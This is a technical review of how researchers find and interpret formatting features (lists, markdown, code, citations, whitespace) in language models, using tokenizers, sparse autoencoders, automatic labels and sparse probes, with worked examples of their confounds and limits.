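# Formatting features in language models: lists, markdown, code and citations

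## What formatting features are and how they are found

A formatting feature is a unit or direction inside a language model that responds to the form of a document, such as the dash that opens a list item, the hash signs before a header, the indentation of a code block, the end of a line, or the bracketed year of a citation. Other features respond to subject matter, such as food. Researchers look for both kinds in the same way. They run a model over a large body of text, record its internal numbers at every word and punctuation mark, and search for units whose values rise and fall with something a person can describe.

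Describing what a unit responds to is the hard part. A unit that is active throughout bulleted ingredient lists may respond to dashes, list layout or recipes, and these seldom appear separately in ordinary web text because recipes tend to have bulleted ingredients.

### From markup to tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a run of spaces or newlines, and gives each token a number. A language model receives these numbers rather than characters or a rendered page, and predicts the next token from the ones before it.

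The tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT models work in two steps. First, a pretokenizer, in practice a pattern-matching rule, splits the text into chunks. Then byte-pair encoding (BPE) builds tokens inside each chunk by applying a set of merges. BPE learned these merges in its own training, by repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols into a new symbol. Merges never cross a chunk boundary (*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026), so a token can be at most one chunk long.

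*Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) gives the splitting rule of GPT-4o, and *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives the older rule of GPT-2. Both rules are simple enough to apply by hand. The table applies them to a two-item list in markdown (a plain-text notation in which a dash opens a list item and double asterisks mark bold), a two-line Python function and a citation. In the table, ␣ stands for a space and ⏎ for a newline.

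| Text | Chunks under GPT-4o's rule | Chunks under GPT-2's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown list | `-` `␣Eggs` `⏎` `-` `␣Flour` `⏎` | the same |
| Python function | `def` `␣add` `(a` `,` `␣b` `):⏎` `␣␣␣` `␣return` `␣a` `␣+` `␣b` | `def` `␣add` `(` `a` `,` `␣b` `):` `⏎␣␣␣` `␣return` `␣a` `␣+` `␣b` |
| (Smith, 1999; Jones, 2001) | `(Smith` `,` `␣` `199` `9` `;` `␣Jones` `,` `␣` `200` `1` `)` | `(` `Smith` `,` `␣1999` `;` `␣Jones` `,` `␣2001` `)` |

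BPE may split these chunks further, so `(Smith` is one token only if the vocabulary contains it. In the list, the dash and the newline are separate chunks. The model keeps a vector for each and makes a prediction after each, just as it does for `␣Eggs`. After the first newline, for example, it has to predict whether another dash follows.

A newline is not always its own token, though. GPT-4o's rule joins punctuation to the newline that follows it, so the function header ends in `):⏎`, and if the first list item had ended in a full stop, its newline would have been part of `.⏎`. A unit that "responds to newlines" therefore responds to several tokens that contain a newline, and perhaps not to all of them. The rule also attaches the last space of an indent to the word that follows, so four spaces before `return` become a run of three spaces and `␣return`.

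No token in the citation is specific to citations. The opening bracket attaches to the surname, the year splits into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, and the commas and semicolon are common in English prose. Any unit that responds specifically to citations therefore has to combine evidence from several tokens.

Tokenizers differ most in their handling of whitespace. Karpathy and Turgutlu show that GPT-2's tokenizer never merges spaces, so a line of code indented by twelve spaces has eleven separate space tokens before its first word. GPT-4's does merge them, and the first merge it learned joined two spaces, which they take as a sign that the training text contained a lot of Python. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes an openly released model whose tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. *TokEval* (2026) used the token counts returned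 by Anthropic's interface to reconstruct approximately how the tokenizer for Claude models splits text. In that reconstruction, spaces, tabs and newlines always fall into separate chunks. *TokSuite* (2025) describes tokenizers that turn every tab, newline and run of spaces into one space. A model that uses such a tokenizer cannot have an indentation feature, because it receives no indentation. A finding about line breaks or indentation in one model family may therefore not hold in another.

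### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the architecture behind all these models, keeps one vector for each token. This is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In GPT-NeoX-20B the update at each layer is

```
x ← x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))
```

where LN rescales the vector, attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network (FF, or MLP) transforms each token's vector by itself. Because of attention, the vector at "Flour" can carry the information that a dash came just before, that this is the second item, or that the page is a recipe. A formatting feature can thus be active on a token that contains no markup at all.

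The hidden units of the MLP, called neurons, were the obvious place to look for features, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So a high value on that neuron does not establish that a citation is present. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a weighted combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at any token.

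Neurons can mix features even without that shortage of room, and Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can give the correct token all the probability there, but must split it evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always splits the probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, because its loss is lower.

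To get features that are easier to read, researchers train a second, much smaller network on the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a vector x, expresses it through a few active units out of many, and rebuilds x from those. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

```
encoder:   f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
decoder:   x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec
loss:      L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)
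```

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry fᵢ(x) is the activation of one latent. The matching row of W_enc is the latent's encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and the matching column of W_dec is its decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstructed vector. The loss combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the sum of the activations that pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. A large λ leaves few latents active but worsens the reconstruction, while a small λ gives a good reconstruction but leaves so many latents active at once that they become hard to interpret.

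The latents together form the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method mainly to the residual stream and required each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be the same. When the two directions can differ, a latent can respond to one thing and promote another. For example, it might detect the end of a list item and raise the probability of a dash.

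Later SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The L1 variant, described above, penalizes the sum of the activations, which is known to also shrink activations that should stay large. The TopK variant from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations at each token. The JumpReLU variant from *Jumping Ahead* (2024) sets every value below a positive threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

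A latent's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. A latent with a density above 10% counts as dense. Density also depends on the text, which matters a good deal for formatting. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens a model has to predict in two corpora. Whitespace made up 8.1 to 9.5% of them in GSM8K, a set of worked school mathematics problems, and 2.5 to 2.8% in Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. A latent for whitespace tokens would therefore look about three times as dense on GSM8K as on Wikitext.

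### Marker, position or genre

Most formatting features can be interpreted in three ways. The marker reading is that the feature responds to particular markup characters, such as `**` or a list dash. The position reading is that its value depends on where a token is in the layout, such as how many characters it is from the last line break or whether it is in the first or fifth item of a list. The genre reading is that the feature responds to a kind of document, such as a recipe or a legal contract, whether or not the usual markup is there.

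The word "format" has more than one meaning. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by "format", which it defines as the style, intent and venue of a page. Format in this sense means genre, so recipes were classed as tutorials, and the definition did not consider whether a page had bullets.

A latent that activates on only one character may not represent that character in general. Cunningham and colleagues found latents in small models that activate only on newlines, only on full stops or only on apostrophes. But the apostrophe latent they studied most closely fails to activate on many apostrophes, and other latents activate on the ones in "I'll" or in "don't". So a latent that activates only on newlines could still be a position feature (newlines after short lines) or a genre feature (newlines in verse).

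A small experiment can distinguish between the readings. It uses a recipe ("Whisk two eggs. Add the flour. Bake for twenty minutes.") and a contract ("The Seller delivers the goods. The Buyer pays the price. Either party may terminate."), each written once as running prose and once with every sentence on its own line behind a dash. The two versions of each text form a matched pair, with the same words and different formatting. The experimenter then records the latent's activation on all four versions.

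| A latent that responds to | Recipe, bullets | Recipe, prose | Contract, bullets | Contract, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list dashes (marker) | active at each dash | silent | active at each dash | silent |
| distance from the last line break (position) | climbs, restarts at each item | climbs throughout | climbs, restarts at each item | climbs throughout |
| recipes (genre) | active | active | silent | silent |
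| bulleted recipes only (marker and genre together) | active | silent | silent | silent |

The last row is the reason for running all four cells. Write R₊ and R₋ for the latent's mean activation on the recipe with and without bullets, and C₊ and C₋ for the contract. Three numbers then describe the result:

```
effect of bullets = ½ [(R₊ − R₋) + (C₊ − C₋)]
effect of genre   = ½ [(R₊ − C₊) + (R₋ − C₋)]
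interaction       = (R₊ − R₋) − (C₊ − C₋)
```

Suppose a latent averages 4 in both bulleted cells and 0 elsewhere. The effect of bullets is 4 and the other two numbers are 0, as expected for a marker feature. If a latent instead averages 4 on the bulleted recipe and 0 elsewhere, the three numbers are 2, 2 and 4. A researcher who tested only the recipe, with and without bullets, would have seen both latents drop from 4 to 0 and called both bullet detectors.

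Cell averages do not distinguish a position feature from a marker feature, because a latent that restarts at every line break also has a different mean with bullets than without. Separating the two requires a comparison within the list, such as moving one item from first place to third to fifth, or putting the same word early and late in a line, while keeping the dashes and words the same. A marker feature keeps its value at every dash, while a position feature changes with the place. Moving an item also changes the text before it, so the results need to be averaged over several orderings. Replacing the dashes with asterisks or numbers tests whether the latent depends on the hyphen character or on list markers in general.

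The two versions of a text have slightly different tokens, since a full stop before a newline may become `.⏎`, so the fair comparison is on the words they share. In a TopK dictionary, a recipe latent may be inactive in the bulleted version only because list latents have pushed it out of the k largest, so its value before the cut should be checked too. A contract written with dashes is also an unusual document, and a latent may be inactive there for that reason. In code, the test works only for some languages. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) notes that removing indentation and line breaks from Java, C# and C++ does not change what the program means (preprocessor directives aside), whereas Python's syntax requires them.

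In ordinary text, bulleted recipes and contracts in paragraphs are common, while recipes in paragraphs and bulleted contracts are rare. The marker and genre rows of the table both predict that the feature is active on bulleted recipes and silent on contracts in paragraphs, so collecting more text of these two kinds does not help show which row is correct.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran a two-by-two test of this design on a related question and showed that the error can be large. Earlier work had trained linear probes, simple classifiers on a model's activations, to tell test prompts from real user requests, and had taken their success as a sign that models represent being under evaluation. But the test prompts were mostly formatted like tests. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, using benchmark questions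 and user requests of matched length, and then had another model rewrite the user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the test template had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than register.

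When Devbunova trained the probe on all four cells, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every user request, rewritten or not, came from a single dataset and the test prompts came from others. The new probe may have learned which dataset a prompt came from. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises the same worry about probes for kinds of reasoning. There, the format of the input alone was enough to separate them perfectly, and the paper proposes a benchmark in which all tasks share the same surface format.

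Whitespace alone can produce a false finding. Li and colleagues disturbed either the early or the late layers of three models and compared the loss of accuracy on GSM8K and on Wikitext. When they pooled all tokens, the early layers seemed to matter more for mathematics. When they split the results by token type, the effect was positive only for whitespace, and excluding whitespace reversed its sign in all three models. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91% of the positions in GSM8K, where a space is often the right answer, so the apparent effect on mathematical reasoning came from whitespace.

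### What each kind of evidence can establish

The most common evidence is a list of activating examples. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers search a corpus for the texts that activate a latent most strongly, then identify what those texts share. Often a second language model writes the description. The list shows that some kind of text is enough to activate the latent strongly, but it omits weaker activations and texts that fit the description without activating the latent. If the corpus is ordinary web text, the list also can't show whether the latent responds to a formatting marker or to the genre in which that marker usually appears.

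Labelled data partly solves this problem. If every token carries a label (inside a table or not, Python or Java, characters since the last line break), a researcher can measure how often the latent is active when the label doesn't apply, and how often the label applies but the latent is inactive. But labels don't fix the uneven cells unless someone has balanced the text first.

Circuit tracing follows a feature's activation back through the layers to the tokens that caused it. Cunningham and colleagues used an early version, searching earlier layers for the latents that activate a closing-bracket latent. Later work often uses transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer. For a citation feature, a trace can show whether the bracket, the surname or the year activated it, which helps distinguish a feature for citation markers from one for a genre of text. The result may not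 hold for inputs other than those traced.

Researchers intervene on a feature to learn what the model does with it. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and steering adds to it or scales it up. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe latent, the score of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect of a latent that helps to complete "let's". This is evidence of what the latent causes, which can differ from what activates it. A large steering push in almost any direction disturbs the output, so *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* recommends a control with random directions. Bricken and colleagues say that a good interpretation of a feature should fit both the texts that activate it, including artificial test texts, and the effects of changing it.

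To learn how much of a dictionary goes to formatting, researchers have to count the latents labeled as formatting, so any labeling errors carry over into the count. The formatting share also depends on the dictionary's width, because a wider dictionary may replace a general latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting). It also depends on whether researchers weight latents by density, the fraction of tokens on which they are active. Without weighting, a latent active on a third of all tokens counts as much as one active on a single token in a million.

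## What the most strongly activating texts show

Reading the texts that activate a unit most strongly takes a minute or two and requires no prior hypothesis, so it can reveal features that nobody would have thought to test for.

### The first catalogues

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons easier to read by changing the model itself. They replaced the usual activation function of the MLP layers with

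```
SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)
```

Softmax turns a vector into positive weights that sum to one, with most of the weight on the largest entries. Multiplying each entry by its weight turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, and shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

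The researchers trained models of 1 to 64 layers and read roughly 20 snippets for each neuron, without knowing whether the neuron came from a SoLU model or an ordinary one. A neuron passed if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the gap was smaller, with 42% of SoLU neurons passing compared with 33% of ordinary ones.

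Some of the neurons they describe respond to formatting. In the early layers, separate neurons respond to the character `<` in Python, in IRC chat logs, and in XML or HTML. This makes sense for predicting the next token, because a value tends to follow `<` in Python, a nickname in a chat log, and a tag name in HTML. Each neuron responds to one marker in one genre, like the latent for bulleted recipes in the two-by-two test, so neither the marker reading nor the genre reading fits on its own.

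The middle layers contain a neuron that seems to help parse the columns of ASCII tables (tables drawn with plain characters). Elhage and colleagues mention it in passing and don't give its exact layer or neuron number. It could respond to vertical bars, to the alignment of the cells or to tabular documents in general.

Larger dictionaries can have more specific latents. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One activates more strongly on the letters in base64 strings and another on the digits. The third was harder to interpret. Its top examples included the token `ICAgICAg`, which encodes six spaces in a row, and when the researchers decoded those examples, they found readable text.

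They trace the digit latent to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. A single-digit token is therefore a sign that the next token won't be a digit. This would be hard to guess from a list of top examples without knowing how the tokenizer works.

Bricken and colleagues also found that some latents in small dictionaries seem to be active on every instance of one token, such as a P that begins a word, and on nothing else. Larger dictionaries had many latents for the same P in different contexts. So a latent that looks like a pure marker feature in a small dictionary may represent several context-dependent features.

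*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. Some of these latents are active at a particular position in a list, whatever the item. The test text had a different list on each line, including numerals, capital letters, first names and Greek letters out of alphabetical order. Commas separated the items on some lines, and only spaces or exclamation marks on others. No line had a dash or a bullet, so these latents don't need one to activate, and they are good candidates for position features.

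The latents are inactive on the first line. Templeton and colleagues think this is because the model doesn't treat the text as containing lists until it reaches the second line. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by adding or removing lines. The lists in the test are also written along a line, so it is unclear whether the same latents track the items in a bulleted list, where each item starts on a new line.

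Another group of latents responds to code syntax. Their activations on a piece of Python, displayed together, look like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. Some of these latents also respond to Java, but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. That suggests they are at least partly language-specific, although the result doesn't show whether they respond to the characters that Python and Java share or to the roles those characters play.

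*Scaling Monosemanticity* also shows that testing a latent on a few purpose-written texts can reveal more than its top examples alone. Latent 1013764 of the smallest dictionary was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python, and it was inactive on typos in English prose, so it didn't represent typos in general. Because it was active on division by zero too, the researchers concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

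### Formatting latents in public dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can run it on a bulleted contract and inspect its latents, but anyone can do this with open models. The website Neuronpedia has a page for each latent in many public dictionaries. Each page shows an automatically generated label, the activation density, the output tokens whose scores the latent raises or lowers most, and the texts that activate it.

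One of these collections is Llama Scope, which the OpenMOSS group trained for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the Neuronpedia labels for three Llama Scope latents related to formatting. Latent 28183 in layer 1 is labeled "code formatting elements in technical documents", latent 96041 in layer 9 is labeled "specified formatting and structural elements within code or markup", and latent 103354 in layer 15 is labeled "formatting and style elements in code or markup languages".

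The layer 15 label could describe three kinds of feature. "Elements" could mean characters such as `**`, `#` or a closing tag, which would make this a marker feature. "Formatting" could mean indentation or the start of a line, which would make it a position feature. "In code or markup languages" describes a kind of document, so the label would also fit a latent that is active throughout HTML pages. The labels in layers 1 and 9 are ambiguous in the same way.

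The Llama Scope pages draw on 24,576 snippets of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens of web text. If the densities on the pages refer to this text, the latent in layer 9 (0.031%) is active on about 975 tokens and the latent in layer 1 (0.012%) on about 380. The density of the latent in layer 15 rounds to 0.000%, so it would be active on fewer than 16 tokens, which is little evidence for a label as broad as "formatting and style elements".

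The output tokens are inconclusive. The tokens whose scores the layer 15 latent raises most include "Terrain", "481" and "micro", none of which is markup. The layer 9 latent raises the score of `_consts` but lowers those of `BuilderInterface` and `chartInstance`, though all three look like code. The weights connecting the latents to these tokens are small, and they measure only each latent's direct effect on the output. In a one-layer model that is the whole effect, so Elhage and colleagues could use it to confirm a base64 neuron, which raised the scores of random mixed-case strings and lowered those of English words. In Llama, the many layers after layer 9 can also use that layer's latent in other ways.

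A label that mentions lists may have nothing to do with layout. Neuronpedia labels latent 57633 in layer 17 of Llama Scope "references to positions or rankings in a list or sequence". But the tokens it promotes include "alphabetical", "alphabet" and "position", which are words about order. The latent might be active on "she finished third" and inactive on the numeral that opens the third item of a list. Running the model on both texts would test this.

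Two labels for the same latent can disagree. Andy Arditi trained a dictionary on layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Neuronpedia shows two labels for its latent 44282. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "Second position/place". OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a longer description about comparative and ranking expressions, with "after", "behind", "second" and "third" as examples. Neither label covers the layout of a list, and only the broader one implies that the latent should be active on "third".

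Some labels name both a marker and a genre. Neuronpedia labels latent 25323, for the MLP output in layer 2 of the small model Pythia-70M, as "symbols and punctuation marks often found in formal documents or code". We can't tell from the label whether the same symbols would activate the latent in a casual message.

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an informal observation about code delimiters in GPT-2 Small. The post describes running 70 synthetic texts in seven categories, ten of them Python, through the model to find latents that activated strongly on many texts in one category and few in the others. The best match for Python, latent 15983, is active on `):` at the end of function and class definitions, on closing brackets, and on keywords such as `for` and `if`. It is also active on mathematical expressions with brackets, which favours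 the view that it responds to markers rather than to code as such. The observation still needs checking, because it rests on only ten Python texts and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post.

The table collects the nearest examples for each layout element. Only the units with a number are easy to look up.

| Element | Nearest example | What people observed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
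| Bulleted lists | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer, no latent number | active at a given place in a list, whatever the item | whether it works for bullets down a page |
| Numbered lists | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17, latent 57633 | label about positions or rankings | list numerals, or words about order |
| Headers | no documented example in these catalogues | – | – |
| Tables | SoLU model, middle layers, no neuron number | seems to help parse ASCII table columns | bars, alignment or tabular documents |
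| Code delimiters | GPT-2 Small, latent 15983, layer not stated | active on `):`, closing brackets and keywords | whether it holds beyond ten Python texts |
| Indentation | no documented example in these catalogues | – | – |

Layer 3 of Llama Scope also has a latent for markdown's bold markers. The empty rows probably reflect what people have chosen to write up, and they aren't evidence that such latents don't exist. Templeton and colleagues present their categories as a partial list of what the dictionaries contain, and one Llama Scope dictionary can have about 131,000 latents.

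One of their results suggests that latents for indentation should be common. For cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, they found that a dictionary is more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reaches roughly one over the number of active latents. With 131,000 active latents, that would be about one token in 131,000. Indented lines are far more frequent than that in any corpus with a fair amount of code, but it is unclear whether a rule found for words also holds for whitespace.

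### How automatic labels are made and scored

With millions of latents, people can read only a small sample, and language models write the labels for the rest. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace the standard procedure to work by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, who used it on neurons. It has four steps:

1. Collect snippets that activate the latent.
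2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what activates the latent. This is the label.
3. Give the label to another language model, along with new text, and ask it to predict the latent's activations there.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The closer the match, the higher the label's score.

Other researchers have a language model write new texts from the label and then check whether these activate the latent. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a description fitted the text at about 1,000 activations of a latent. For the four latents they examined this way, the text at the strongest activations fitted the description very well, and the text at weaker activations fitted it less well.

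A label can get a high score in step 4 and still be wrong. Suppose a latent is active only on the dashes of bulleted recipes, and the scoring model is given ten snippets. Five are bulleted recipes that activate the latent, and five are random paragraphs of news and fiction that don't. The labels "list dashes", "recipes", "bulleted recipes" and "formatting elements in cooking pages" would all get a perfect score, because each correctly predicts which snippets activate the latent.

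If we replace two of the random paragraphs with a bulleted packing list and a recipe in running prose, "list dashes" is wrong about the packing list and "recipes" is wrong about the prose recipe, so each scores nine out of ten. Only "bulleted recipes" still gets all ten. But documents like these are rare in a random sample, so the usual scoring rarely rewards a labelling model for being precise about formatting.

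Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a latent. In early trials, these texts were less likely to activate it when the model was given the latent's automatic description along with example snippets than when it was given the snippets alone. After inspecting some of them, they attributed this to descriptions that are sometimes too general.

Low label scores can also be misleading. Tian and colleagues looked at latents that had low scores but were reliably active on similar new text, and most seemed easy to interpret. A low score may therefore reflect a bad label or a bad prediction rather than a latent that is hard to interpret.

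### Texts that fit the label but leave the latent inactive

Every text in a latent's top twenty can fit the label while the latent is inactive on most of the texts that the label describes. Bricken and colleagues treat these as two separate properties:

```
specificity = P(text fits the label | latent is active)
sensitivity = P(latent is active | text fits the label)
```

Specificity here means what statisticians call precision. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 list dashes, and a latent is active on 1,000 of them and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 10%. All of its top examples are list dashes, so someone who reads only those won't see the 9,000 dashes it misses.

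Elhage and colleagues pointed out this weakness in their own method, since their evaluators saw text that didn't activate a neuron only when it was in the same snippet as text that did. In a note added after publication, they also became more pessimistic about what top examples can show, because a neuron that activates strongly on one thing may activate weakly on others.

Bricken and colleagues could check both the specificity and the sensitivity of a latent that responds to Arabic script, because the script has its own characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. However, the latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" in a random sample, and another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places. Few formatting features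 would be as easy to check, since the same dash can open a list item, join two words or serve as a minus sign.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one cause of such gaps feature absorption. A general latent, such as one for mathematics, is inactive on some of the text it should cover because a narrower latent, such as one for algebra, is active there instead. This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty.

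Suppose the model represents a list dash with a vector p of length one, and adds a perpendicular vector c, also of length one, when the item is a link. A dictionary can rebuild p + c in two ways:

```
dash latent along p and link latent along c:   activations 1 and 1,  penalty 2λ
one "linked item" latent along (p + c)/√2:     activation √2,        penalty ≈ 1.41λ
```

Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The dash latent is then inactive on every linked item. Its top examples are still all list dashes, so its label may still be "list dashes".

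Tian and colleagues measured the sensitivity of thousands of latents without relying on labels. For each latent, they took 15 snippets from 2 million tokens of text. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a sample that favoured stronger ones. Each snippet had the activating token in the middle and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts that shared whatever the snippets had in common. The prompt listed formatting, such as newlines, punctuation and citations, as one possible shared feature. A latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

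They ran the test on Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. They sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 met their conditions for the test. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 latents whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label score is a weak guide to whether a latent covers what its label describes.

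A latent might fail the test because the new texts were bad imitations. To check this, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their latent with real activating snippets, without knowing which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the other real snippets mixed in as a control. Only one failed text seemed unrelated. The sample is small, but it suggests that most failures were due to the latents rather than bad imitations.

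Eight latents with high label scores had a sensitivity of zero. For three of these, the new texts may have put the relevant words right at the beginning, with no context before them.

Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity. In Gemma Scope, it was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those of a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents are active, and it also appeared in seven other sets of dictionaries, each with a different type of SAE. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a wider dictionary has more narrow latents to take over parts of the general ones. So when a latent in a very wide dictionary has clean examples of Python brackets, there is more reason to suspect that other latents handle some of the brackets.

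These averages probably describe formatting latents less well than latents for words. Tian and colleagues excluded any latent that was inactive on more than a tenth of its own shortened snippets, because such a latent's failure on new text would prove little. They also excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples. Together, the two conditions removed 51% of latents at the smallest Gemma Scope width and 79% at the largest. In a separate set of 112 smaller dictionaries, the snippet condition alone raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

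Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour simple features that don't need much context. Position features often need more. With ten tokens before the activating one, a snippet can contain the dash and text of one short list item, but perhaps not both of the items that come before a third. It is even less likely to contain a table's header row. A latent for the third item or for a table column could therefore be excluded before the test begins, even if it is reliably active in whole documents.

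## Matching features to document source, programming language and position

Researchers can also start from a property of the text and search for neurons or latents whose activations match it. For example, they can label each file with its programming language, or each token with its distance from the last full stop, and compare activations with those labels. The labels can cover whole documents, so the method also suits position features, which short snippets tend to miss.

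### Sparse probing

A good score from a probe (a simple classifier on a model's activations) that can use every neuron in a layer shows that the layer contains the information, but not which neurons carry it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits each probe to k neurons and varies k. With k = 1, a good score means that one neuron and a threshold are almost enough to predict the label. If the score is good only at k = 50, the information is spread over many neurons.

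The simplest version has four steps:

1. Run the model over labelled text and record the activation of every neuron in one layer.
2. For each neuron, take its mean activation on text with the label and subtract its mean on text without it.
3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression to those alone.
4. Score the result on new text, and repeat for other layers and other values of k.

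The score is F1, which combines precision and recall (specificity and sensitivity, in the terms of Bricken and colleagues):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose 111 of 1,000 code files are in Go, and a probe selects 120 files, of which 100 are in Go. Its precision is 100/120, or 0.83, its recall is 100/111, or 0.90, and its F1 is 0.87. A probe that selected every file would have an F1 of only 0.20.

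Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 labels on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and PubMed. The table gives F1 averaged over all models and labels, using the best layer for each.

| Neurons used (k) | Random neurons | Largest mean difference | Search for the best set |
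|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.902 |

On average, one well-chosen neuron does almost as well as eight. The last column comes from an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set of neurons, but the researchers limited it to a minute and it often ran out of time. It did only slightly better than comparing means. The scores call for some caution, because eight neurons picked at random reach 0.755. Many of these labels go along with so many differences in the text that almost any handful of neurons will carry some information about them.

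A low score at k = 1 is harder to interpret. The feature may be in superposition, or the label may cover several narrower features, each with its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of words in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of them, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and internet posts that use capitals for emphasis. The larger model would then score worse at k = 1 even though it represents capitals in more detail.

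### Programming languages, LaTeX and source corpora

Three of the label sets describe a document's form or origin. For programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues took 5,397 stretches of code from the GitHub part of the Pile, each 512 tokens long, in nine languages. They labelled the files with a language-recognition program and kept only those whose label had a confidence above 90%. They averaged each neuron's activation over the stretch, leaving out the first 50 tokens because files often open with licences and other boilerplate. Accuracy was lowest for HTML and XML, probably because those files contain a lot of ordinary prose.

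To study document source, they used 8,413 stretches of text from nine parts of the Pile, including GitHub, PubMed abstracts, arXiv papers, court opinions, patents and the Enron emails. They again averaged each neuron's activation over the whole stretch.

The LaTeX labels are finer. LaTeX is the markup language used to write most arXiv papers, and the labels mark individual tokens as part of a title, an abstract, a reference, a subscript, a numerator and so on. The researchers labelled only what is inside the markup. In a subscript, for example, they labelled everything between the braces but not the opening `_{`, so a neuron that responds only to those opening characters would score poorly. For numerators, half of the negative examples were denominators, so a neuron that responds to fractions in general would also score poorly.

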